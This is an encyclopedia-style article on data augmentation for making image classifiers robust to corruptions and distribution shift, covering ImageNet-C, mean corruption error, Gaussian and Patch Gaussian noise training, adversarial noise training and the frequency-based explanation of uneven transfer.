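# Data augmentation for robustness to image corruptions and distribution shift

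## Image corruptions, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Data augmentation for robustness is a way of training image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, so that they make fewer errors on pictures unlike their training images. Researchers alter copies of the training images, for instance by adding noise or repainting them in the style of an artwork, and train the classifier on these copies with the original labels. The errors they want to prevent come from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data on which people later test or use it. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs may later have to label cartoons or photographs taken in fog or with a shaking camera.

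A corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, changes the low-level appearance of an image but leaves its content recognisable. An algorithm that adds fog to existing test images produces a synthetic shift. A natural shift occurs in unmodified images collected differently from the training set, such as drawings of dogs when the training set contained photographs of them. Most augmentation methods for robustness date from 2018 or later and were evaluated largely on one synthetic benchmark, ImageNet-C. The main dispute in the field is how far progress on that benchmark carries over to other shifts.

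### Classifiers, ImageNet and ordinary augmentation

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, scores every label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes such a network as a few operations that repeat from layer to layer: filters that respond to patterns in the image, a non-linear step, and pooling, which shrinks the result before the next round. The filters are learned during training, which adjusts them in small steps that lower a penalty for wrong answers on labelled examples.

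Those examples usually come from ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version that became standard, which consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled by hand with one of 1,000 object categories. The training set has about 1.2 million images, and researchers measure error on separate validation images. Error fell quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates in the annual ImageNet competition, including 16.4% for a network called AlexNet in 2012 and 3.57% for ResNet in 2015, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human. These are top-5 error rates, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. Robustness papers mostly use the stricter top-1 error, for which only the best guess counts, and call it "clean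 error" when it is measured on ordinary, unaltered test images.

These papers mostly use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with about 25 million trainable parameters. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, a design that made very deep networks practical to train. ResNet-50's clean error on ImageNet is 23.9%. For quicker experiments, researchers use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019, *AugMix*).

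Data augmentation was routine long before researchers used it to improve robustness to corruptions such as fog. Each time a training image is used, the software crops it at random and randomly flips it left to right. A cropped, mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays the same. The network rarely gets exactly the same pixels twice, which makes them harder to memorise, and it learns that an object's position and the direction it faces do not determine its class. However, Hendrycks and colleagues note that even networks trained on shifted images remain highly sensitive to a shift of a single pixel. Cropping and mirroring also leave a photograph's grain and sharpness much the same, so they expose the network to little additional noise or blur.

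### From adversarial examples to everyday corruptions

Until about 2018, much of the research on robust classifiers concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong while a human would still name them correctly. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could cause such errors. Many proposed defences followed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty of the papers on these defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change its pixels by no more than a small fixed amount.

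They found no real system whose attackers had to follow such rules. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this easier because they raised the error rate on unaltered images.

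Later work showed that 18 of the defences were weaker than their inventors had reported, even against the restricted attacks they were designed to resist. One defence for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset did hold up against those attacks, but it failed when Gilmer and colleagues tried other kinds of changes. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only background pixels, by any amount. When they drew a random line across the digit, they needed a median of six tries to produce an error. They recommended that researchers set aside whole families of content-preserving changes during training and test on those. They considered this a more reliable measure than accuracy under a restricted worst-case attack.

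Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the same paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. For almost every image, a simple attack can find an error in a region so thin that random noise would never land there. His objection applies when there is an attacker, but for a camera in bad weather, the frequency of errors matters more.

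According to a second line of argument, adversarial examples are the worst case of distribution shift rather than a separate problem. Image models learn any regularity that helps on the training data, including superficial ones that people never notice. A shift that disturbs those regularities raises the error rate whether or not an adversary caused it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a standard test of robustness to common image corruptions. They followed the example of speech recognition researchers, who had for years published test recordings with realistic noise and cared more about street sounds and background chatter than about adversarial audio.

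### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution of images x with correct labels y, and C a collection of corruptions c, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

In words: pick a corruption, apply it to every image, record the accuracy, and average over corruptions. Adversarial robustness replaces the average by a worst case:

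$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

Here δ is a change to the pixels and ε is its maximum size. An image counts as a success only if no permitted change produces an error. (Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum in front of the probability, which taken literally would apply one δ to all images. The usual practice, which Gilmer and colleagues describe, is to search for the worst δ for each image separately.) The corruptions don't depend on the model under test, whereas an attacker tailors δ to it.

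The two quantities are related, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed for random noise. Their starting point is a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, and suppose that a fraction μ of the noisy copies comes out wrong. The distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is then fixed:

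$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of σ√3072, about 5.5. A failure rate of one in a hundred among random changes of size 5.5 therefore implies a failing change more than twenty times smaller.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the model misclassified it 1% of the time, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. Adversarial errors are therefore about as near as one would expect from the same networks' error rates in random noise, so Ford and colleagues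 advised people who build defences to test them on ImageNet-C as well.

Training on adversarial examples, which protects a model against worst-case small changes to an image, does not make it robust to every corruption. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained this way and found that it made more errors than AlexNet in simulated fog. It also misclassified 46.2% of clean images, about twice the usual rate for a ResNet-50.

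### How the test sets are built

ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images, corrupted by an algorithm in 15 ways at five levels of severity each, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew the corruptions from four families and meant the images for testing, not for training. The levels range from changes that can be hard to notice to ones that can nearly destroy the image. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption between images, so the pattern of fog, for example, differs from one to the next. Because the images are saved as JPEGs, all of them are also lightly compressed, including those in the noise and blur sets.

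The table lists AlexNet's error on each corruption, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50's error as a percentage of AlexNet's. All figures come from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's error relative to AlexNet's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random arrival of light particles | 89.4 | 82 |
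| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus | Lens out of focus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | Textured window or panel | 82.6 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion | Fast-moving camera | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom | Camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
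| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions | 85.3 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy file storage | 60.7 | 77 |

Four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) are for tuning a method before the final test. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Its usual score is the simple average of the error over all corruptions and severities.

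ImageNet-P, from the same paper, measures the stability of a model's predictions. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which one of ten perturbations changes a validation image very slightly at each step, for example by shifting it sideways one pixel or brightening it a little. The score is the probability that the model's prediction changes from one frame to the next, divided by the same probability for AlexNet. For noise, each noisy frame is compared with the clean one instead. The score doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score. ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the only change was a slight rescaling.

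ImageNet-R tests a natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, mostly by searching Flickr for terms such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Paid annotators discarded images that did not show the right object, and graduate students checked the rest. The original ImageNet annotators were told to accept only photographs, so a network trained only on ImageNet has had few renditions in its training data. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Unlike the fog in ImageNet-C, a rendition changes material, outline, colour and background at once, and it has no adjustable severity.

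### Mean corruption error

A raw average over ImageNet-C would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the brightness images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error by AlexNet's. If E(s,c) is the top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error of a model f is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

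and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Researchers write it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's error rates on fog at the five severities are 40, 52, 64, 76 and 88%, and AlexNet's are 64, 74, 82, 88 and 92%. The sums are 320 and 400, so the model's corruption error for fog is 320/400, or 80%, meaning it makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet.

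But the model may have started out with fewer errors on clear pictures too. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Suppose the invented model has a clean error of 24% and AlexNet has one of 44%. Fog then raises the model's average error by 40 percentage points, to 64%, and AlexNet's by 36, to 80%. The relative corruption error is 40/36, or about 111%. It is above 100% because fog raises the model's error more than AlexNet's, even though the model still has the lower error in fog.

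Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, a clear improvement on AlexNet, but its relative mCE was 105.0. Each of the later networks in their main comparison scored above 100 on the relative measure, and they concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Their figures imply an average error under corruption of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. This was roughly 35 points above clean error for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50, so the gains on corrupted images came almost entirely from better recognition in general.

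That conclusion depends somewhat on how robustness is calculated. The relative measure compares rises in error in percentage points, and a network with a low clean error has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images and ResNet-50 kept about 51%, which looks like progress. ResNeXt-101, a larger descendant of ResNet, also improved on the relative measure, reaching a relative mCE of 80.1 and an mCE of 62.2 without any special training. ResNet-50 still got most corrupted images wrong, and augmentation researchers set out to reduce those errors.

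mCE averages the 15 corruption errors with equal weight, so zoom blur counts as much as JPEG compression, although the definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its frequency in the world. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions that AlexNet already handled fairly well. Removing one percentage point of average error on brightness lowers the brightness corruption error by 1.8 points, while the same improvement on impulse noise lowers the impulse noise corruption error by 1.1.

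An mCE is meaningful only relative to the baseline from the same set of experiments, because baselines differ between papers. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50, whereas a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error scores 76.7 elsewhere. The two baselines nearly agree on Gaussian noise (79 and 80) but differ widely on fog (75 and 66). *The Many Faces of Robustness* contains both numbers, 76.7 in its main comparison and 80.6 for a ResNet-50 from a different codebase. AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes simple image operations, scored 68.4 in its own paper, 12.2 points below the baseline there. Comparing that 68.4 with the older 76.7 would understate the gain by about a third.

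## Training on corrupted images and on noise

The most direct way to make a classifier robust to blurred or noisy images is to train it on such images. This works well for the exact distortions used in training. Early evidence on whether it also helps with other distortions was mostly discouraging, but a 2020 paper found that training with plain random noise, at the right strength, helps with many of them.

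### Training on the distortion itself

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) started with VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned copies of it, which means they briefly continued the training, using a different mixture of sharp and blurred images for each copy. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent for the original network and three of these copies.

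| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned on heavy defocus only | Fine-tuned on sharp images and heavy defocus | Fine-tuned on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 16.1 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| Heavy defocus | 61.0 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 60.5 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Sideways motion | 83.3 | 28.0 | 80.6 | 88.5 |

The network trained only on heavy defocus performed very well on heavily defocused images but was nearly useless on sharp photographs. Adding sharp images to the training data fixed this and lowered accuracy on defocus by only half a percentage point. With sharp images included, training on defocus also improved accuracy on camera shake but slightly reduced it on sideways motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while sideways motion removes it in only one. Training on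 camera shake, which they simulated with 10,000 random camera paths, improved accuracy on all three types of blur.

They also tried sharpening the blurred pictures before classifying them. Even when they gave the sharpening algorithm the exact blur to undo, accuracy on heavy defocus was 87.0%, no better than that of a network fine-tuned on a range of defocus blurs. The algorithm also took about four minutes per picture.

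In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran a broader experiment that compared people with networks. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. Across 82,880 trials, people handled nearly all of the twelve kinds of distortion better than three standard networks did. Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether training on distorted pictures would close the gap.

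They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the same 16 categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet's training images. The distortions included low contrast, blur, rotation and two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random number to each pixel, with every value between −w and w equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Some networks each trained on a single distortion, and others on an even mixture of uniform noise and one other distortion. Two more networks each trained on everything except one of the two kinds of noise.

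Networks trained on a single distortion beat the human volunteers on that distortion by a wide margin, so ResNet-50 can clearly recognise objects in heavy noise. On other distortions, this training slightly improved performance in a few cases and worsened it in others. The most striking failure involved salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, which look much alike to a person. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at chance on uniform noise, and training on uniform noise barely helped with salt-and-pepper noise.

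Training on more kinds of distortion did not reliably prepare networks for distortions they had not seen. The networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better on a few unseen distortions, but they had also trained for twice as long, and Geirhos and colleagues thought the longer training might account for most of the improvement. The two networks trained on everything except one type of noise handled all eight of their training conditions well, but their accuracy on the missing noise was only 11 to 14%. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation with distortions might not be enough, since nobody can train on every possible distortion.

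The networks were more accurate than people but still made different kinds of mistakes. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the responses from this experiment and looked for one-way confusions, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People had weak one-way tendencies in 71% of category pairs, compared with 50% for networks trained on one distortion and 58% for networks trained on mixtures of noise.

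### Gaussian noise at the right strength

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported a more hopeful result than the 2018 paper in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each training batch. To make a noisy image, they added a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and clipped the results to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

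Rusak and colleagues tuned σ by trying nine values, and also by drawing σ at random from a set of values for each image. A single σ of about 0.5 worked best, which is higher than the 0.38 used for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They compared the values by accuracy on ImageNet-C itself, so the benchmark served partly as tuning data and the scores are probably a little high.

With σ = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4% and mCE fell from 77 to 64. Clean accuracy hardly changed (76.1% to 75.9%). But Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and shot noise and impulse noise resemble it. Rusak and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy without these three, which rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Averaging their corruption errors over the other twelve corruptions gives a fall from about 76 to 69. The three noise corruptions account for somewhat more than half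 of the improvement in mCE, and the rest is transfer to corruptions not in the training set.

The transfer was uneven. Accuracy rose from 27 to 38% on frosted-glass blur, from 45 to 55% on pixelation and from 53 to 62% on JPEG compression. It didn't change on contrast or brightness, and it fell from 46 to 44% on fog. These differences are related to the image frequencies each corruption affects.

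When Rusak and colleagues drew σ from the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise, the network's score rose on the noise corruptions but fell from 47.1% to 45.2% on the others. Matching the test noise more closely made the training less general. They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and is one of the four extra corruptions outside the main 15. That network scored 46.4% on the whole of ImageNet-C.

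### Patch Gaussian

Adding noise to the whole picture can lower clean accuracy, because it hides the fine detail that helps a network tell similar objects apart. A year before Rusak's paper, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, looked for a way to avoid this loss. In their tests, Cutout, an existing augmentation that blanks out a random square of each training picture, tended to raise clean accuracy but did not make networks more robust to noise. Noise over the whole picture made them more robust to noise but tended to lower clean accuracy.

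Patch Gaussian combines the two by adding noise only inside a square. For each training picture, the steps are:

1. Choose the side length of the square. For CIFAR-10 this was fixed at about 25 of the picture's 32 pixels. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was a random number up to 250, where pictures are 224 pixels wide.
2. Choose a random point in the picture as the centre of the square. Part of the square may fall outside the picture.
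3. Draw the noise strength σ at random between 0 and a maximum, usually 1.0.
4. Make a copy of the picture, add Gaussian noise of that strength to every pixel value, and cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Paste the noisy pixels into the original picture inside the square and leave everything else untouched.

Adding Gaussian noise inside a square is the same as ordinary Gaussian noise when the square is very large. When the noise is very strong, it destroys everything inside the square, which is close to Cutout.

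Gontijo Lopes and colleagues set a minimum clean accuracy and, among the networks that met it, chose the settings of the one most robust to Gaussian noise at six strengths. They did not tune on the corruption benchmark. This rule selected a maximum σ of 1.0 for noise in patches, compared with 0.1 for noise over the whole image.

On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, whole-image noise lowered clean accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 96.6%. With the ordinary network's corruption error set to 100, whole-image noise reduced the error to 88.7 and Patch Gaussian reduced it to 79.7. Excluding the noise corruptions, the figures were 99.5 and 85.8, so weak noise over the whole image barely helped with other corruptions, whereas strong noise in patches reduced their error substantially.

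The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Patch Gaussian lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 75.3 to 71.4, or from 76.3 to 73.6 with the noise corruptions excluded, but its clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4% to 76.0%. ResNet-200, a much deeper network, lost no clean accuracy, and its mCE fell from 67.5 to 60.4. Patch Gaussian also slightly improved both networks' results on fog, whereas adding noise to the whole image made those results worse.

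Patch Gaussian leaves part of most images clean, while Rusak and colleagues left half of the images entirely clean. Both methods let the network train on strong noise and still learn from undamaged detail. With ResNet-50, the simpler method of Rusak and colleagues achieved an mCE about seven points better than Patch Gaussian's, though they had tuned it on the benchmark.

### Noise that adapts to the classifier

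Gaussian noise is a convenient choice, but there is no reason to think it is the most useful noise to train on. Rusak and colleagues therefore had a second, very small network learn which noise does the most damage, while the classifier learned to withstand it. They called this adversarial noise training. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

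Here x is a training picture, y its correct label and D the training data. The classifier f has weights θ. The noise network, or generator, has weights φ, which determine the distribution p of its noise patterns δ. The clip operation scales δ to a fixed length ε and keeps the pixel values of the noisy picture between 0 and 1. L is the loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label. The two expectations average this loss over pictures and over random draws of noise.

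The generator adjusts its parameters φ to produce noise that maximizes the average loss, and the classifier adjusts its weights θ to minimize that maximum. If the length of the noise were not fixed at ε, the generator could raise the loss by adding enough noise to hide the image. Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, the typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.

Removing the max, and fixing p as a bell curve, gives ordinary Gaussian augmentation. Adversarial training, which the previous section described as protection against worst-case small changes, has the max in a different place:

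$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training tailors the perturbation δ to each image, but the generator in adversarial noise training does not take the image as input. It learns a single noise distribution that degrades the classifier's accuracy across the whole dataset, which is closer to how a bad camera sensor behaves.

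The generator passes random numbers through four small layers. In the basic version, it treats every pixel position separately, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbour. Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Half of the images in each batch are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it. The earlier versions are included to keep the classifier accurate on noise it has already been trained on. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%. Rusak and colleagues also regularly replaced the generator with one trained from scratch, in case the old one was stuck at a poor solution.

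The learned noise was much more damaging than Gaussian noise. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified a typical picture when Gaussian noise reached a length of 39, or when learned noise reached only 16. After adversarial noise training, these lengths rose to 137 for Gaussian noise and 95 for learned noise. The table compares the methods on ImageNet-C, using the ResNet-50 results that Rusak and colleagues report.

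| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Accuracy without the noise corruptions (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 77 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 71 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 64 |
| Adversarial noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 62 |
| Adversarial noise, linked neighbouring pixels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 63 |

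Compared with well-tuned Gaussian noise, the adversarial version gained 1.7 points overall but only 0.6 outside the noise corruptions. Plain Gaussian noise already provided most of the transfer to blur, weather and digital corruptions. Training the two networks against each other may not matter much either. When Rusak and colleagues drew noise at random from the distributions that earlier generators had learned, accuracy without the noise corruptions was almost the same, at 47.3%. The version in the last row lets the noise at neighbouring pixels vary together, which makes it look more like snowflakes, and accuracy on snow rose from 36 to 39%.

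The strength of the distortion matters for ordinary adversarial training too. Rusak and colleagues tested another group's adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C was ten points below that of a standard network. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that the changes used to train such networks were too large. On CIFAR-10-C, a standard network scored 74.6%. Adversarial training that allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, the usual limit, gave 73.8%, but a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy by less than a point, so the effect may be mostly limited to small images.

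### Why the 2018 and 2020 results differ

The two papers disagree most clearly about noise. In the 2018 paper, networks trained on one type of noise performed very poorly on another. In the 2020 paper, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, which is essentially salt-and-pepper noise in colour, from 24% to 57%. The experiments differed in at least five ways, and later work makes some explanations for the disagreement more likely than others.

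The number of classes is probably not the reason. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, also used 16 categories, and their network, trained on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with Gaussian noise, did generalise to salt-and-pepper noise made by the 2018 recipe. However, Gaussian training did not help with a smoother, cloud-like noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together. Jang and colleagues also collected 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog. A 1,000-category network trained on both Gaussian and cloud-like noise recognised more of these vehicles than a standard network did, and the two networks did equally well in clear weather.

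Starting from a trained network may help, but it isn't essential. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch, whereas Rusak and colleagues and Jang and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained on clean photographs. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained with Gaussian noise from scratch. But Kireev and colleagues raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 55.2% by training from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes with noise added to half of the images.

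The same experiment supports the idea that clean pictures matter. When every training picture had noise, accuracy was 46.7%, slightly below that of a network trained without noise. Kireev and colleagues explain this as a kind of overfitting. Gaussian noise of a given σ almost always moves a picture by nearly the same distance, so a network trained only on such pictures becomes fitted to that amount of noise. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks had a lower loss on pictures with roughly its training noise than on clean ones. However, they chose the best σ separately for each mixture, and on CIFAR-10 the half-clean mixture used noise twice as strong as the all-noisy one. Clean pictures may therefore help partly by allowing stronger noise in training.

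Clean images can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2018 networks trained on everything except one type of noise also had clean images in their training data, and they still scored close to chance on that noise.

Rusak and colleagues point to noise strength, saying that the 2018 noise was far more severe. A rough calculation partly supports this. Geirhos and colleagues first converted their images to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 30%, then added uniform noise with a half-width w of up to 0.9. The standard deviation of such noise is w/√3, or 0.52 at the top level. Ignoring clipping, this is equivalent, relative to the reduced contrast, to Gaussian noise with σ = 1.7 on a full-contrast image, more than four times the strongest in ImageNet-C. But only three of the eight noise levels in the 2018 training clearly exceeded ImageNet-C's range, so the networks were also trained on plenty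 of moderate noise. Nobody has repeated the 2018 experiment with only the noise strength changed.

Another explanation, which is conjecture, is the low contrast of the images. All the information about the object lay in grey values between 0.35 and 0.65, so a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise could learn to ignore pure black and pure white pixels, which would not help it with uniform noise. A network trained on full-contrast images with Gaussian noise could not filter out noisy pixels this way, because they can have any value that a clean pixel can.

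The choice of test also makes the results look further apart than they are. ImageNet-C averages over mild and severe corruptions, so a network can gain several points without handling the hardest images. Ford and colleagues had already found a small overall improvement from Gaussian noise in 2019. They trained InceptionV3 from scratch with noise of varying strength on every image, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 3.9 points. When Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same architecture, with a σ of 0.4, the gain was 7.9 points. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the three noise corruptions, where Ford and colleagues' network gained about 4 points and Rusak and colleagues' gained about 20. On the other twelve corruptions, the gains were 4.0 and 4.9 points.

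## Image frequencies and why noise training helps unevenly

Training on Gaussian noise makes a network better at recognising images seen through frosted glass and worse at recognising them in fog. The usual explanation is that some corruptions mainly disturb fine detail while others disturb broad areas of light and dark, and that noise training makes networks rely less on the detail and more on the broad areas. This explains the results on noise, fog and contrast well, but it explains those on blur and JPEG compression less well.

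### Low and high frequencies

In a photograph of a lawn under a clear sky, the sky shades from pale to deep blue over hundreds of pixels, while the grass switches between light and dark every few pixels. Gradual changes, as in the sky, are low spatial frequencies, and rapid changes, as in the grass, are high frequencies. A Fourier basis pattern contains just one frequency and looks like evenly spaced, parallel stripes that fade smoothly between light and dark. Any picture is a sum of such patterns with different strengths and positions, which can be calculated with the Fourier transform. Adding one more pattern to a photograph overlays it with stripes without changing any other frequency.

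Photographs have most of their energy (squared strength) at low frequencies, but networks can classify them using either low or high frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when they kept only the lowest frequencies, even though the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% when they kept only high frequencies that people can barely see.

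### Sensitivity heat maps

To measure which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one pattern at a time to the test pictures:

$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here x is a picture, and v is the strength of the pattern added to it. U is the pattern, scaled to length 1, and the grid point (i, j) fixes its frequency and direction. The sign r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. In the heat map, the colour at each point (i, j) shows the network's error rate with that pattern added. The lowest frequencies are at the centre, and higher ones are further out. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel value by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

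The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and some patterns of this strength cut its accuracy to below 30%. A network trained with Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at higher frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest ones. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had the same effect. When Yin and colleagues added random noise from a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the standard CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

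Gaussian noise has the same average energy at every frequency. A photograph has little energy at high frequencies, so the noise obscures its fine detail but leaves its low frequencies usable. A network trained on noisy pictures therefore does best by relying on low frequencies. Adversarial changes to a standard network's inputs are also spread about evenly across frequencies, so adversarial training pushes the network toward low frequencies too. After either kind of training, a corruption that disturbs low frequencies does more harm than it did before.

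### Where the corruptions have their energy

To find which frequencies a corruption affects, researchers subtract the clean picture from the corrupted one, take the Fourier transform of the difference, and average the result over many pictures. Yin and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10-C, and *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) did it for ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the differences made by fog, frost, brightness and contrast are concentrated at low frequencies, while those made by noise and blur have relatively more energy at high frequencies. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the blurs and snow in a middle-frequency group and treats elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression as mixed.

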